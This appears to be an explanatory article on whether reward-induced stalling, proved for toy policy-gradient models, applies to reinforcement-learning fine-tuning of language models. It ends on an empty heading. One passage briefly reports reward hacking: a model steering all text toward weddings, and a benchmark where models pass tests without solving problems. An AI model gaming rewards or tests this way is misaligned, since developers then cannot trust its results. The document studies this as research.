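# Whether proxy-reward stalling in toy policy-gradient models carries over to fine-tuning large language models

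## The question and the background it needs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it after pretraining to train large language models to follow instructions, write working code or solve mathematical problems. They usually use policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

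In April 2026 researchers proved that policy gradient can get stuck in a simple mathematical model of training. It can move probability onto outputs that earn a middling reward and leave it there for a very long time, while better outputs become rarer. As a result, a reward function that wrongly marks down the middling outputs can speed up training compared with a correct one. The proof covers a far simpler system than a language model and does not show whether the same thing happens when a developer fine-tunes a neural network on thousands of prompts.

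### One prompt, two requirements

A prompt might ask for a few words about the sea and add two requirements: the answer must start with a verb, and each later word must begin with the letter of the alphabet that follows the previous word's initial. "Watch the waves roll in" meets only the first requirement, while "Admire blue currents drifting eastward" meets both. A model will often start with a verb by chance, but alphabetical chains are hard to produce.

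A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt; the initial policy is that distribution at the start of reinforcement learning. A softmax policy gives each output y a score s(y), also called a logit, and turns scores into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Only differences between scores matter, so an output whose score rises can still lose probability if other scores rise faster. A language model applies the softmax to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and multiplies the results, which still leaves each complete answer with a single probability.

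The ground truth reward measures exactly what the user wants. Here it is a full-correctness reward, which gives 1 to an answer that meets both requirements and 0 to any other. The proxy reward is the one the developer trains on. It may be the same function or a partial reward that gives 0.5 for each requirement met. Under the partial reward, "Watch the waves roll in" earns 0.5. It is a mediocre output while the policy's average reward is below 0.5, because its reward is then above that average but below the best available.

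That comparison with the average drives the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the advantage of an action as its benefit relative to the average action. For complete answers this is the reward minus the policy's current average reward, A(y) = r(y) − V. If every output has its own independent score, policy gradient changes the scores at the rate

ds(y)/dt = π(y) A(y).

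The advantage sets the direction of each output's change. Because it is multiplied by the output's probability, common outputs move a lot and rare ones hardly at all, however good they are. For simplicity, suppose only three answers exist and the developer uses the partial reward. The average reward is then 0.36.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of score | Relative rate of change of probability |
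|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both requirements | 0.01 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.006 | −3.2% |
| Starts with a verb only | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.098 | +6.0% |
| Meets neither | 0.29 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.104 | −14.3% |

The best answer has by far the largest advantage, but the score of the verb-only answer rises about fifteen times as fast because the policy produces that answer seventy times as often. Under the softmax, the last column is each answer's score change minus the probability-weighted average of all the score changes (0.038 here). The best answer's probability falls because its score rises by less than this average. The time unit is arbitrary.

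Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and explain why it persists. As the policy concentrates on a mediocre output, the small probability left on worse outputs keeps the average reward just below the mediocre output's reward. The mediocre output therefore keeps a positive advantage, and its high probability leaves its update nearly undiminished, while the best output's tiny probability shrinks its update. They illustrate this with three outputs worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Once the policy sits almost entirely on the second, the best output receives the largest update only if it is at least four times as likely as the worst. This required ratio rises as the second reward approaches the first. Starting from probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from the second output. In this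 setting, theory guarantees that a softmax policy eventually reaches the optimum, so self-trapping only delays it.

All these figures use the exact gradient, which is computed over every possible output. This is trivial for three outputs but impossible for a language model, so training uses a sampled gradient, estimated from a few outputs drawn from the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for instance, estimates advantages by evaluating several outputs for the same prompt (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Its standard form uses group normalisation, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Sampling changes the example because the best answer may not be drawn. If that answer has a probability of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight samples will not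 contain it.

### Where the reward comes from

For many qualities a developer wants, such as helpfulness or tact, nobody can write the ground truth reward down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets round this in two steps, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe in detail. First the developer trains a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's preferences between outputs to give each output a score, or picks a published one. Then policy gradient maximises that score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy:

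average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, r the reward model's score, π₀ the initial policy, KL a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and λ the weight of the penalty. There is one reward, for the complete answer, so the literature commonly treats an episode as one prompt and one action. Because human judgement is expensive, researchers often estimate how training affected the ground truth reward by using a second, large "gold" reward model in its place.

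Other tasks have answers that a program can check. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the reward comes from what *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls a deterministic checker, such as a symbolic verifier for mathematics or a suite of unit tests for code. The common set-up, which *F-GRPO* (2026) writes out formally, samples a group of complete responses to each prompt and gives each response one of two rewards, depending on whether its final result is correct. Together AI describes training DeepSWE, a software-engineering agent, in this way. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test in a selected set within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

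### Stalling and reward hacking

Stalling is a long period in which the policy keeps producing mediocre outputs and the reward barely rises, although better outputs exist. Most discussion of imperfect rewards concerns a different failure, reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the ground truth reward falls. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of weddings scored so highly that the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Models can also hack checkable rewards. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark of programming problems that gives models many opportunities to pass the test cases without solving the problem.

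In the wedding case the optimisation worked but the reward was wrong. Even a ground truth reward with no errors can stall a policy if it grades answers finely and scores good ones just below the best. Hacking shows up on a training curve as a growing gap between proxy reward and independent evaluation. In a stalled run both plateau, which an engineer could easily mistake for the limit of what the model can do. An engineer trying to fix hacking looks for bad outputs with the highest scores, but to fix a stall they would look at outputs with middling scores that the model already produces often, including some that deserve those scores.

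### What depends on the answer

The answer affects whether to give partial credit, which is an open choice in code generation, where a program may pass seven tests out of ten. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the conventional binary reward with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. *Beyond Binary* (2026) favours partial credit but finds a bias when every test counts equally, and proposes a weighted version to correct it. Partial credit is attractive mainly because it gives the policy something to learn from when complete success is rare. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards progress along a reference solution even on problems where no sampled attempt reaches the goal. It designs the reward so that the best policies under it are exactly the best policies under a reward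 for final success. That guarantee does not address stalling, which concerns how long a policy takes to reach the optimum.

The other decision is how to choose a reward model. Benchmarks mostly compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of preference examples in which the model scores the preferred output highest. Razin and colleagues proved that this can mislead, because training speed also depends on reward variance, meaning how much the reward varies among outputs the policy is likely to produce for a prompt. If the variance is low, the gradient nearly vanishes and training is very slow, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The same reward model can induce high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so Razin and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can judge reward models well without considering the policy they will train.

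Stalling would be another reason to distrust plain accuracy. An output that scores below the policy's average does not attract probability, so ranking it above a better output may do no damage. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore a version of ranking accuracy that does not penalize errors in which every dispreferred output scores below the policy's average reward. Whether to prefer it to plain accuracy depends partly on whether language models behave as the theory predicts.

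### Four claims

"Stalling carries over to language models" bundles together several claims that could have different answers:

- (a) Training draws a language model towards mediocre outputs that start out more likely than the best ones.
- (b) This attraction lowers the probability of the best outputs.
- (c) The resulting delay is long compared with a real training budget.
- (d) Lowering the reward of the mediocre outputs removes the delay.

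Claim (b) does not follow from (a), even in the three-answer example. If the best answer still starts at 1%, but the verb-only answer starts at 50% and the worst answer, which meets neither requirement, starts at 49%, the verb-only answer's score rises sixteen times as fast as the best answer's. The attraction is therefore as strong as before. Yet the best answer's probability rises at first, by about 1% per unit of time, because the worst answer loses so much probability that both others gain. The best answer's probability starts to fall only once the verb-only answer has a larger share.

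Claim (c) is about magnitudes, and the mathematics is of little help in estimating them because time in the proof is continuous and has no fixed relation to update steps. A developer, however, trains for a set number of steps. A plateau of fifty steps in a run of a thousand would support (a) and (b) but have little practical effect.

The example supports (d) as long as the gradient is exact. Cutting the reward of the verb-only answer to 0 makes the best answer gain about 1.6% per unit of time at the start, whereas under partial credit it lost 3.2%. With sampled gradients, the same change could leave most groups without a rewarded answer, and a group whose rewards are all zero provides no learning signal. Training would then stall for a different reason. So (d) can fail in practice even if the other three claims hold, and it is the claim that matters most to a developer deciding whether to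 give partial credit.

### The distance between the proof and practice

The researchers who proved the April 2026 theorem name three simplifications in their setting.

- The policy is a linear softmax policy. Each output has a fixed feature vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. In a neural network the features themselves change during training, and practice at starting with a verb may make a fully correct answer more likely as well. Claim (b) is the most exposed to this.
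- The gradients are exact. Real runs work from a handful of samples per prompt, so chance decides whether a rare good output has any influence at all.
- There is a single input. Real runs spread their updates over many prompts that share one set of parameters, and what the model learns on one prompt can help or hinder it on another.

They hold that the insights still apply in practice and support this with experiments on language models of roughly one to three billion parameters.

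Razin and colleagues took a similar step from simplified theory to language models. They also assumed exact gradients and, for some results, a tabular policy, in which every output has its own trainable score. They then found the predicted effects of reward variance in models of up to 8 billion parameters that they trained with sampled gradients. But their central result, that low reward variance makes training slow, already applied to neural networks, because it holds for any policy that generates text token by token through a softmax. The stalling theorem covers only linear softmax policies, so evidence that neural networks stall has to come from experiments.

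## What the toy result proves, and under which conditions

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove the stalling theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They assume a single prompt, a linear softmax policy and exact gradients. They also treat training as a continuous flow, in which the parameters move along the gradient at every instant, because developers usually fine-tune language models with small learning rates. In this setting they can write down exactly how every score changes.

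### How the scores move

Write φ(y) for the feature vector of output y and θ for the parameters, so that the output's score is ⟨φ(y), θ⟩. The average reward is V = Σ π(z) r(z). Differentiating the softmax gives π(z)(φ(z) − φ̄) as the gradient of π(z), where φ̄ is the probability-weighted average of all the feature vectors. Putting this into V and collecting terms gives

∇V = Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z).

The parameters move along this gradient, so the score of y changes at the rate ⟨φ(y), ∇V⟩. Written out, this is Proposition 1 of the paper:

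ds(y)/dt = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all outputs z other than y. The first term is the output's effect on its own score. The second is the effect of the other outputs, which depends on how far their features overlap with those of y. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (each of length one and at right angles to all the others), the second term vanishes and the rate is π(y) A(y), as in the three-answer example. The main theorem assumes orthonormal features. Overlap can lengthen a stall or remove it.

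Probability appears in the formula because the gradient measures how much the average reward changes when a score changes slightly. Raising an output's score by a small amount δ raises its probability π by about π(1 − π)δ. If π is 0.0001, the increase is only about 0.0001δ, so the average reward barely changes. A large advantage cannot make up for this. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no advantage can exceed 2, whereas probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

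The formula also implies that the average reward never falls under this flow, so an output whose reward starts below the average stays below it. With orthonormal features, that output's score then falls throughout training, which is the basis of harm-aware accuracy.

Under Proposition 2, the other result, a wrong reward for a very unlikely output hardly matters, but this guarantee is short-lived. If the wrong rewards are off by at most 1, the proposition guarantees that policies trained on the correct and wrong rewards stay within 0.01 of each other in total variation distance only when the affected outputs have a combined initial probability of at most 0.02·e^(−10T), where T is the training time. This limit is about one in a million for one unit of time and about 10⁻²⁴ for five, and stalls last far longer than five units.

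### A simulation worked by hand

Shang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with simulations in which the best output earns 1, a mediocre output earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. In one of them the best output starts at a probability of 0.05 and the mediocre one at 0.5. Suppose that three bad outputs share the rest equally and that the features are orthonormal. The average reward is then 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0. If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the average is −0.9. The starting rates are:

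| Output | Probability | Reward | Score change | Probability change | Altered reward | Score change | Probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | −0.004 | 1 | 0.095 | +0.006 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | +0.133 | −1 | −0.050 | −0.012 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1 | −0.150 | −0.043 | −1 | −0.015 | +0.002 |

The probability changes follow from the score changes as in the three-answer example, but are given in absolute rather than relative terms. Under the correct reward, the weighted average of the score changes is 0.135, above the best output's 0.050. Under the altered reward, the average is −0.027, the mediocre output no longer has a positive advantage, and the best output gains probability from the start. The bad outputs also gain a little at first, although their rewards are below average, because the mediocre output's score falls faster than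 theirs.

Training on the correct reward soon makes the best output much less likely. Write p for its probability and b for the combined probability of the bad outputs. The mediocre output beats a bad output by 1.8 and loses to the best one by 0.2, so its advantage is 1.8b − 0.2p, which is positive when the bad outputs are more than a ninth as likely as the best one. Mei and Osband give a threshold ratio for three outputs, which is 4.5 with these rewards once the policy is concentrated on the mediocre output. Treating the bad outputs as one, the best output starts out a ninth as likely as they are and keeps losing probability until it is 4.5 times as likely.

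In the numerical solution, the best output's probability drops from 0.05 to about 0.0002 before it recovers. By then the average reward is within 0.0001 of 0.8, and it takes roughly 35,000 units of time to reach 0.9. A policy trained on the altered reward reaches 0.9, measured by the correct reward, in about 16 units, so in this example the wrong reward makes training about 2,000 times faster.

Much of the delay depends on the number of bad outputs. If a single bad output held the entire 0.45 probability, the best output would gain probability at first, and the policy would need several hundred units of time instead of 35,000. Updates push a bad output down in proportion to its probability, so three smaller bad outputs fade more slowly than one large one and prolong the self-trapping. A language model has an enormous number of bad outputs, which would make the delay far longer if each had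 its own independent features. But these outputs share parameters, so a single update can suppress many of them together.

### What earlier theorems left open

Researchers had known for some years that softmax policies can be slow to train. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) gave the first proof that policy gradient with exact gradients reaches the optimum when every action has its own parameter. Their proof for the plain method gives no convergence rate, and they warned that gradients become very small when a policy almost always chooses a suboptimal action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that the gap to the optimal reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The constant in this bound depends on the lowest probability that the best action reaches during training,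 so the guarantee is weak if that probability becomes very small.

In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved that, in some problems where a policy makes a sequence of decisions, the number of iterations needed to converge grows as the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in the effective horizon. The effective horizon measures how far ahead rewards matter. Convergence is this slow even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. Their construction needs many states and a long horizon, whereas the stall in the simulation needs only one decision.

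Plateaus can also last longer when more actions are available. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, study policies that learn from logged data, as recommendation systems do. They adapt earlier proofs to show that, for a common family of objectives, gradient ascent stays trapped on some problems for a number of iterations on the order of the number of actions. The proof does not establish how often such problems arise.

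The closest earlier result is from Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. They proved that optimising any average reward under a softmax is sensitive to the initial parameters, and called this effect a gravity well. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) lists this sensitivity and slow convergence as two known defects of the softmax gradient. According to Shang and colleagues, the 2020 analysis showed only that a policy already concentrated on a suboptimal output takes a long time to leave it. The analysis did not establish when a policy becomes that concentrated or how far the concentration goes.

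### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2, the detailed version of the main result, compares two training runs from the same initial policy. One maximises the ground truth reward, and the other maximises a proxy reward that is identical except that it gives the mediocre output the lowest reward. The ground truth reward gap is Δ₁ between the best and mediocre outputs and Δ₂ between the mediocre and bad ones, and the mediocre output's reward is r_med. The best output has initial probability p, and all bad outputs together have initial probability b. The theorem assumes orthonormal features and two further sets of conditions.

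- Assumption 1 fixes the rewards. There is one best output and one mediocre output, both with positive rewards, and all other outputs share a single reward of zero or less.
- Assumption 2 restricts the initial policy. The best output must be rare: p < M · min{0.01, (21/(1100(Δ₁ + Δ₂)))^(7/3), Δ₂²}^(13/14), where M is the smaller of 1 and 0.05 · r_med^(2/7)/(Δ₁ + Δ₂). The bad outputs must hold a little probability but not much: b must lie between 0.05 · r_med and 0.1 · r_med, and must also be at least 2(p/M)^(7/13)/Δ₂.

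Now choose a tolerance ε smaller than Δ₁ and measure the time until the average ground truth reward comes within ε of the best possible. With the ground truth reward, this takes at least C₁ · p^(−14/13). With the altered reward, it takes at most C₂ · p^(−1). The constants are

C₁ = 2√2 · M^(14/13) · Δ₁ · r_med · (1 − e^(−√2(Δ₁ − ε))) / ((Δ₁ + Δ₂)(1 + 8Δ₁)),

C₂ = (r_best + 1)² / (ε²(r_best − V₀)),

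where r_best is the best output's reward and V₀ the initial average of the altered reward. As p shrinks towards zero the first time grows faster than the second, so the difference between them can exceed any number.

The proof for the first run tracks the mediocre output's probability, m. While the average reward is below r_med, the bad outputs lose probability. Shang and colleagues show that during this phase p falls at a relative rate of at least 0.3 · m² times the mediocre output's advantage, and m rises at a rate of at most 2.1 · m²(1 − m) times the same advantage. Dividing one inequality by the other eliminates time and the advantage, so when 1 − m shrinks by some factor, p shrinks by at least the seventh root of that factor.

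This link produces the unusual exponent. Let γ = (p/M)^(14/13), where p takes its initial value. By the time the average reward is within √γ of r_med, 1 − m has shrunk to about √γ. The seventh root of √γ is γ^(1/14), so the best output's probability has fallen from about γ^(13/14) to about γ, ignoring constants. It keeps falling until the average reward is within γ of r_med, when all outputs other than the mediocre one have a combined probability of order γ. The length of the gradient is at most 2(Δ₁ + Δ₂)(1 − m), so the policy moves away slowly, taking a time of order 1/γ, which is p^(−14/13).

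The second run is simpler because every output except the best now has the same below-average reward, so no other output competes with the best one for probability. The best output's probability grows at least in proportion to its own square, and integrating this growth rate gives a time of order 1/p.

Low initial reward variance does not explain the stall, because the ground truth reward starts with higher variance than the altered reward (Remark 1). In the hand-worked simulation, the initial variances are 0.82 and 0.19 respectively. The variance collapses later, as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, and is about 0.00016 when the best output reaches its lowest probability. Razin and colleagues' result on low variance therefore explains the plateau once the policy has reached it. A developer who picked the reward with the higher variance before training would choose the wrong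 one here.

### When the proxy reward creates the mediocre output

In Theorem 2, the mediocre output has a middling ground truth reward, and the proxy helps training by wrongly giving it the lowest reward. Corollary 1 swaps the two reward functions, so the output has the lowest ground truth reward and the proxy wrongly gives it a middling one. The same bounds apply, so training stalls on the proxy but not on the ground truth reward. Partial credit is an example of this kind of proxy error if only full correctness counts as success.

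Shang and colleagues present this as a harm distinct from reward hacking, since the best output still has the highest proxy reward. During the stall, however, the two look alike. With the simulation's numbers, the average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.8 while the average ground truth reward falls from −0.9 to almost −1. An engineer watching both curves would take this for reward hacking, although much longer training on the same proxy would eventually raise the ground truth reward.

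How long the stall lasts depends heavily on how close the mediocre reward is to the best one. In the three-answer example, the verb-only answer starts at 70% and earns partial credit of 0.5, halfway between failure and success. The correct answer's probability falls to about 0.3%, and the average proxy reward takes roughly 800 units of time to reach 0.9, compared with roughly 80 under a full-correctness reward. This tenfold delay is serious but much smaller than the two-thousandfold delay in the simulation, where the mediocre reward is much closer to the best and three bad outputs keep the average down. When the policy almost always gives the mediocre output and there is only one bad output, the length of the stall grows roughly as 1/Δ₁², where Δ₁ is the gap between the best and mediocre rewards. Halving that gap therefore makes the stall about four times as long, before counting the slight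 increase in Δ₂.

### How far the theorem reaches

The simulation stalls badly, but its starting probabilities are far outside the theorem's conditions. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, Assumption 2 requires the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad outputs with between 4% and 8%, so the mediocre output must start with at least 92%. In the simulation, the three probabilities are 5%, 45% and 50%. For any rewards, the assumption limits the bad outputs to at most 10% and the best output to almost nothing, so the mediocre output always starts at roughly 90% or more.

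The theorem therefore settles only part of the open question. It shows how far a policy concentrates on a mediocre output once it already favours that output heavily, and that the best output keeps losing probability along the way. It does not cover the earlier move from 50% to 90%, where the evidence comes from the simulations and the equations themselves.

The guaranteed speedup is also small. The ratio of the lower bound to the upper bound grows only as p^(−1/13), so doubling it requires the best output's initial probability, p, to shrink by a factor of 2¹³, or 8,192. With the simulation's rewards and ε = 0.1, C₁ is about 0.0002 and C₂ about 200. The lower bound then exceeds the upper bound only when p^(−1/13) is greater than about 990,000, which means p below about 10⁻⁷⁸. Choosing the most favourable ε raises this threshold for p only about tenfold. For larger p, the theorem does not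 establish that the altered reward is faster.

It would be a mistake to conclude that real stalls need such tiny probabilities, because both bounds are very loose. Suppose p is one in ten million and a single bad output holds 6%, which satisfies the assumptions. The theorem's bounds can then be compared with an approximate solution of the same equations:

| | Ground truth reward | Altered reward |
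|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | at least 7,000 | at most 2 billion |
| Approximate solution | about 40 trillion | about 3 million |

The bounds don't determine which run is faster, but in the approximate solution the run trained on the ground truth reward is slower by a factor of more than ten million. The lower bound is loose mainly because the proof uses the factors 0.3 and 2.1, while the true values approach 1 and 2 near the mediocre output when there is one bad output. With those values, the best output's probability shrinks with the square root of 1 − m instead of the seventh root, and the stall lasts for a time of order p^(−2). The three-output run by Mei and Osband also shows that long stalls occur at ordinary probabilities.

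The useful evidence for claim (c), which concerns the length of the delay, is therefore how the equations behave at realistic starting points. The theorem's bounds add little. If the gradient is exact and the outputs do not share features, the equations predict long delays even when the best output starts with a probability of 5%.

With partial credit, the formal conditions are far from a working training set-up. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the fully correct answer must start with a probability below about eight in a million, and the partly correct one must have a probability of at least 95%. The two bounds separate only when the fully correct answer's starting probability is below about 10⁻⁶⁹. Even at eight in a million, a developer who sampled eight answers at a time would see a fully correct one in only about one group in 16,000, whereas an exact gradient includes that answer in every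 update.

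## Replacing exact gradients with sampled ones

A sampled gradient can miss a rare output. The chance that N samples include an output of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Shang and colleagues used from 4 to 96 samples per prompt with language models. An output with a probability of 0.001 has a 0.4% chance of appearing in 4 samples and a 9% chance of appearing in 96.

### What each draw does

Suppose again that every output has its own score. REINFORCE, the simplest sampled gradient, draws one output y and changes the score of each output z by

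η (r(y) − B) (1[z = y] − π(z)).

Here η is the learning rate, B is a baseline (usually an estimate of the average reward), and 1[z = y] equals 1 for the drawn output and 0 for all others. Averaged over all possible draws, the change is η π(z) A(z), which matches the exact gradient. The best output gets the same total push on average, but it gets this push in rare, large updates when it is drawn, and no direct push in between.

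The formula also shows how each draw contributes to the trap. In the simulation with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the baseline is about 0.8 when the policy sits almost entirely on the mediocre output. If the trainer then draws the best output, its score rises by about 0.2η and the mediocre output's score falls by as much, so the best output gains 0.4η on the mediocre one. If the trainer draws a bad output, that output's score falls and nearly all of the compensating rise goes to the mediocre output, which gains 1.8η on the best one. One draw of a bad output therefore cancels 4.5 draws of the best output, the same threshold ratio that the exact equations give.

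Shang and colleagues repeated their simulation with REINFORCE, drawing one output per step with no baseline and a learning rate of 0.1. The mediocre output started at a probability of 50% and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. Training still stalled when the mediocre output's reward was 0.8. At that learning rate, ten draws correspond to about one unit of time, so the 35,000 units in the exact solution would take about 350,000 draws.

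The rerun shows that the stall does not depend on exact gradients, but it covers only five outputs and one learning rate. Even at 5%, the best output initially turns up about once in twenty draws, so the rerun does not test what happens when a good answer is missing from most early batches. Leaving out the baseline also adds noise, because every draw of the mediocre output then reinforces it, even when the average reward has already reached 0.8.

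### Noise can lock a policy in or free it

Classical optimisation theory predicts that learning depends on the curvature of the objective and the noise in the gradient estimates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that this prediction fails in reinforcement learning, even for problems with a single decision. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains why for natural policy gradient, a method that rescales the gradient to suit the geometry of the policy. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline makes this method converge to the optimum, even though the variance of its gradient estimates remains unbounded. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so a few lucky draws of a mediocre output do not commit the policy to it. Common methods for training language models also subtract a mean reward, which should make early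 lock-in less likely than in the REINFORCE rerun.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that ordinary policy gradient with sampled updates and a constant learning rate eventually reaches the best output in single-decision problems, with an error proportional to 1/t after t updates. The sampling noise shrinks whenever progress becomes small, and no output's probability can fall faster than about 1/t, so the policy never stops sampling any output. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this result to any constant learning rate.

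Neither result rules out a long delay. If the best output's probability falls as c/t and each step samples one output, training will sample the best output only about 7c times on average between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

Noise does not reliably free a stuck policy either. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that when a softmax policy concentrates on one action, the usual estimator loses both its signal and its noise. Their alternative changes only the sampled action's score. Random variation in the reward then keeps shifting that score until the policy no longer concentrates on one action, and a baseline set too high pushes the policy towards trying every action. Little of this helps a language model, because a deterministic checker or a fixed reward model gives the same answer the same reward every time, leaving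 no reward noise to exploit. Garg and colleagues also point out that averaging over larger batches weakens the random shifts.

### Group normalisation and the length of a stall

Suppose a trainer draws 96 answers to the prompt about the sea. Of these, 95 start with a verb but fail the other requirement, so they earn 0.5 each, while one meets both requirements and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.051. Group normalisation gives the correct answer an advantage of about 9.7 and each of the others −0.1. RLOO, a method that subtracts only the mean reward of the other samples, gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.005. With group normalisation, one better answer among N gets an advantage of √(N − 1), whether the others all earn 0.5 or all earn 0.99.

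The effect on the length of a stall is easiest to derive when only two outputs are left. Let p be the probability of the better one and Δ the reward gap. Under the plain gradient, the two scores move apart at the rate 2Δp(1 − p), so

dp/dt = 2Δ p²(1 − p)²,

and the time to grow from a small p₀ to one half is about 1/(2Δp₀). In a very large group, the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it cancels the gap and gives

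dp/dt = 2 (p(1 − p))^(3/2),

so the time is about 1/√p₀. With a gap of 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.0001, the escape time falls from about 10,000 units to 100. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same factor, 1/√(p(1 − p)), for GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1.

Groups used in practice are too small to get the full benefit of normalisation. If p is far below 1/N, most groups don't contain a better answer, and normalisation multiplies the average speed by only √(N − 1)/Δ. With a gap Δ of 0.5, this factor is about 19 for groups of 96 samples and 3.5 for groups of four. The escape time then grows in proportion to 1/p₀, as it does without normalisation.

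Group size also matters when bad outputs are present. In very large groups, normalisation divides the whole gradient by one number, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. The best output's probability in the simulation would still fall to about 0.0002, but by the same equations the run would take roughly 550 units instead of 35,000. A run on the altered reward, which lowers the mediocre output's reward to −1, would take at most 16 units, so the stall would still make training more than thirty times slower.

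In smaller groups, normalisation also changes the path. Once the policy is so concentrated on the mediocre output that a group of 96 rarely contains more than one other sample, a lone bad sample is normalised to −9.7 and a lone best one to +9.7, although their rewards differ from the mediocre one by 1.8 and 0.2. The best output then needs to be only half as likely as the bad ones to gain on the mediocre output, instead of 4.5 times as likely. A rough calculation of the average update for groups of 96 puts the best output's lowest probability near 0.4% and the length of the whole run at about a hundred units. That is still several times longer than under the altered reward, but far shorter than 35,000. Normalisation changes little under partial credit of 0.5, because the two reward gaps are equal and the threshold is already one half.

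The equalising effect also disappears when a good and a bad sample share a group. With 94 rewards of 0.8, one of 1 and one of −1, the good sample's advantage is only 1.2, while the bad sample's is still −9.7. The bad sample inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the good sample's advantage.

If all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the group gives no reward gradient. At the lowest point of the exact simulation, about 98% of groups of 96 would consist entirely of mediocre outputs. Full-correctness rewards carry the same risk. In one language-model setting where correct answers were rare at first, Shang and colleagues found that the model trained with such a reward learned both requirements in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. Results differed even between runs with the same random seed, because GPU computation is not fully deterministic.

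### Clipping, Adam and the penalty for drifting

GRPO inherits clipping from an older method, PPO. Both can take several gradient steps on one batch, and clipping limits how far those steps move the policy. It has no effect if the trainer takes only one step per batch. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Shang and colleagues set this fraction at 0.2 in their partial-credit experiments. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 therefore stops being pushed up at 0.0012, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. At 20% per batch, going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 34 batches, each of which must contain the token.

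Adam, the optimiser in the same experiments, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. The steps therefore don't necessarily shrink with the gradient, which weakens the argument that a concentrated policy must move slowly, but only if the whole gradient shrinks together. If one prompt stalls while others are still learning, the others keep the shared parameters' gradients large, and the stalled prompt's contribution stays relatively small. Adam also cancels some of the speed that group normalisation adds, because multiplying every gradient by the same constant hardly changes Adam's steps.

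The penalty for drifting from the initial policy in effect subtracts λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward of output y. At the simulation's lowest point, the best output is about 250 times less likely than at the start. With λ = 0.01, the weight in Shang and colleagues' reward-model experiments, the penalty would add 0.055 to the best output's reward and subtract 0.007 from the mediocre output's. This would widen the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.26 and shorten the stall somewhat. But the softmax still multiplies the best output's update by its tiny probability, and the partial-credit experiments used no penalty.

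Clipping and normalisation can also make an algorithm depart from the policy gradient even on average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on random rewards. No policy is better than any other under such rewards, so the true gradient is zero on average and performance should stay flat. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that approximates natural policy gradient, but shifted considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised performance under one random seed and lowered it under another.

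They then tested a choice between two equally good actions. With REINFORCE, the policy favoured neither action, but with GRPO it drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. The asymmetry in clipping would produce this drift, but the experiment does not separate the effect of clipping from that of normalisation. A bias towards common outputs would deepen a stall for reasons unrelated to mediocre rewards, so a stall under GRPO is weaker evidence for the theory than the same stall under RLOO. Shang and colleagues used RLOO for their main reward-model experiments but GRPO for partial credit.

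### Removing the negative advantages

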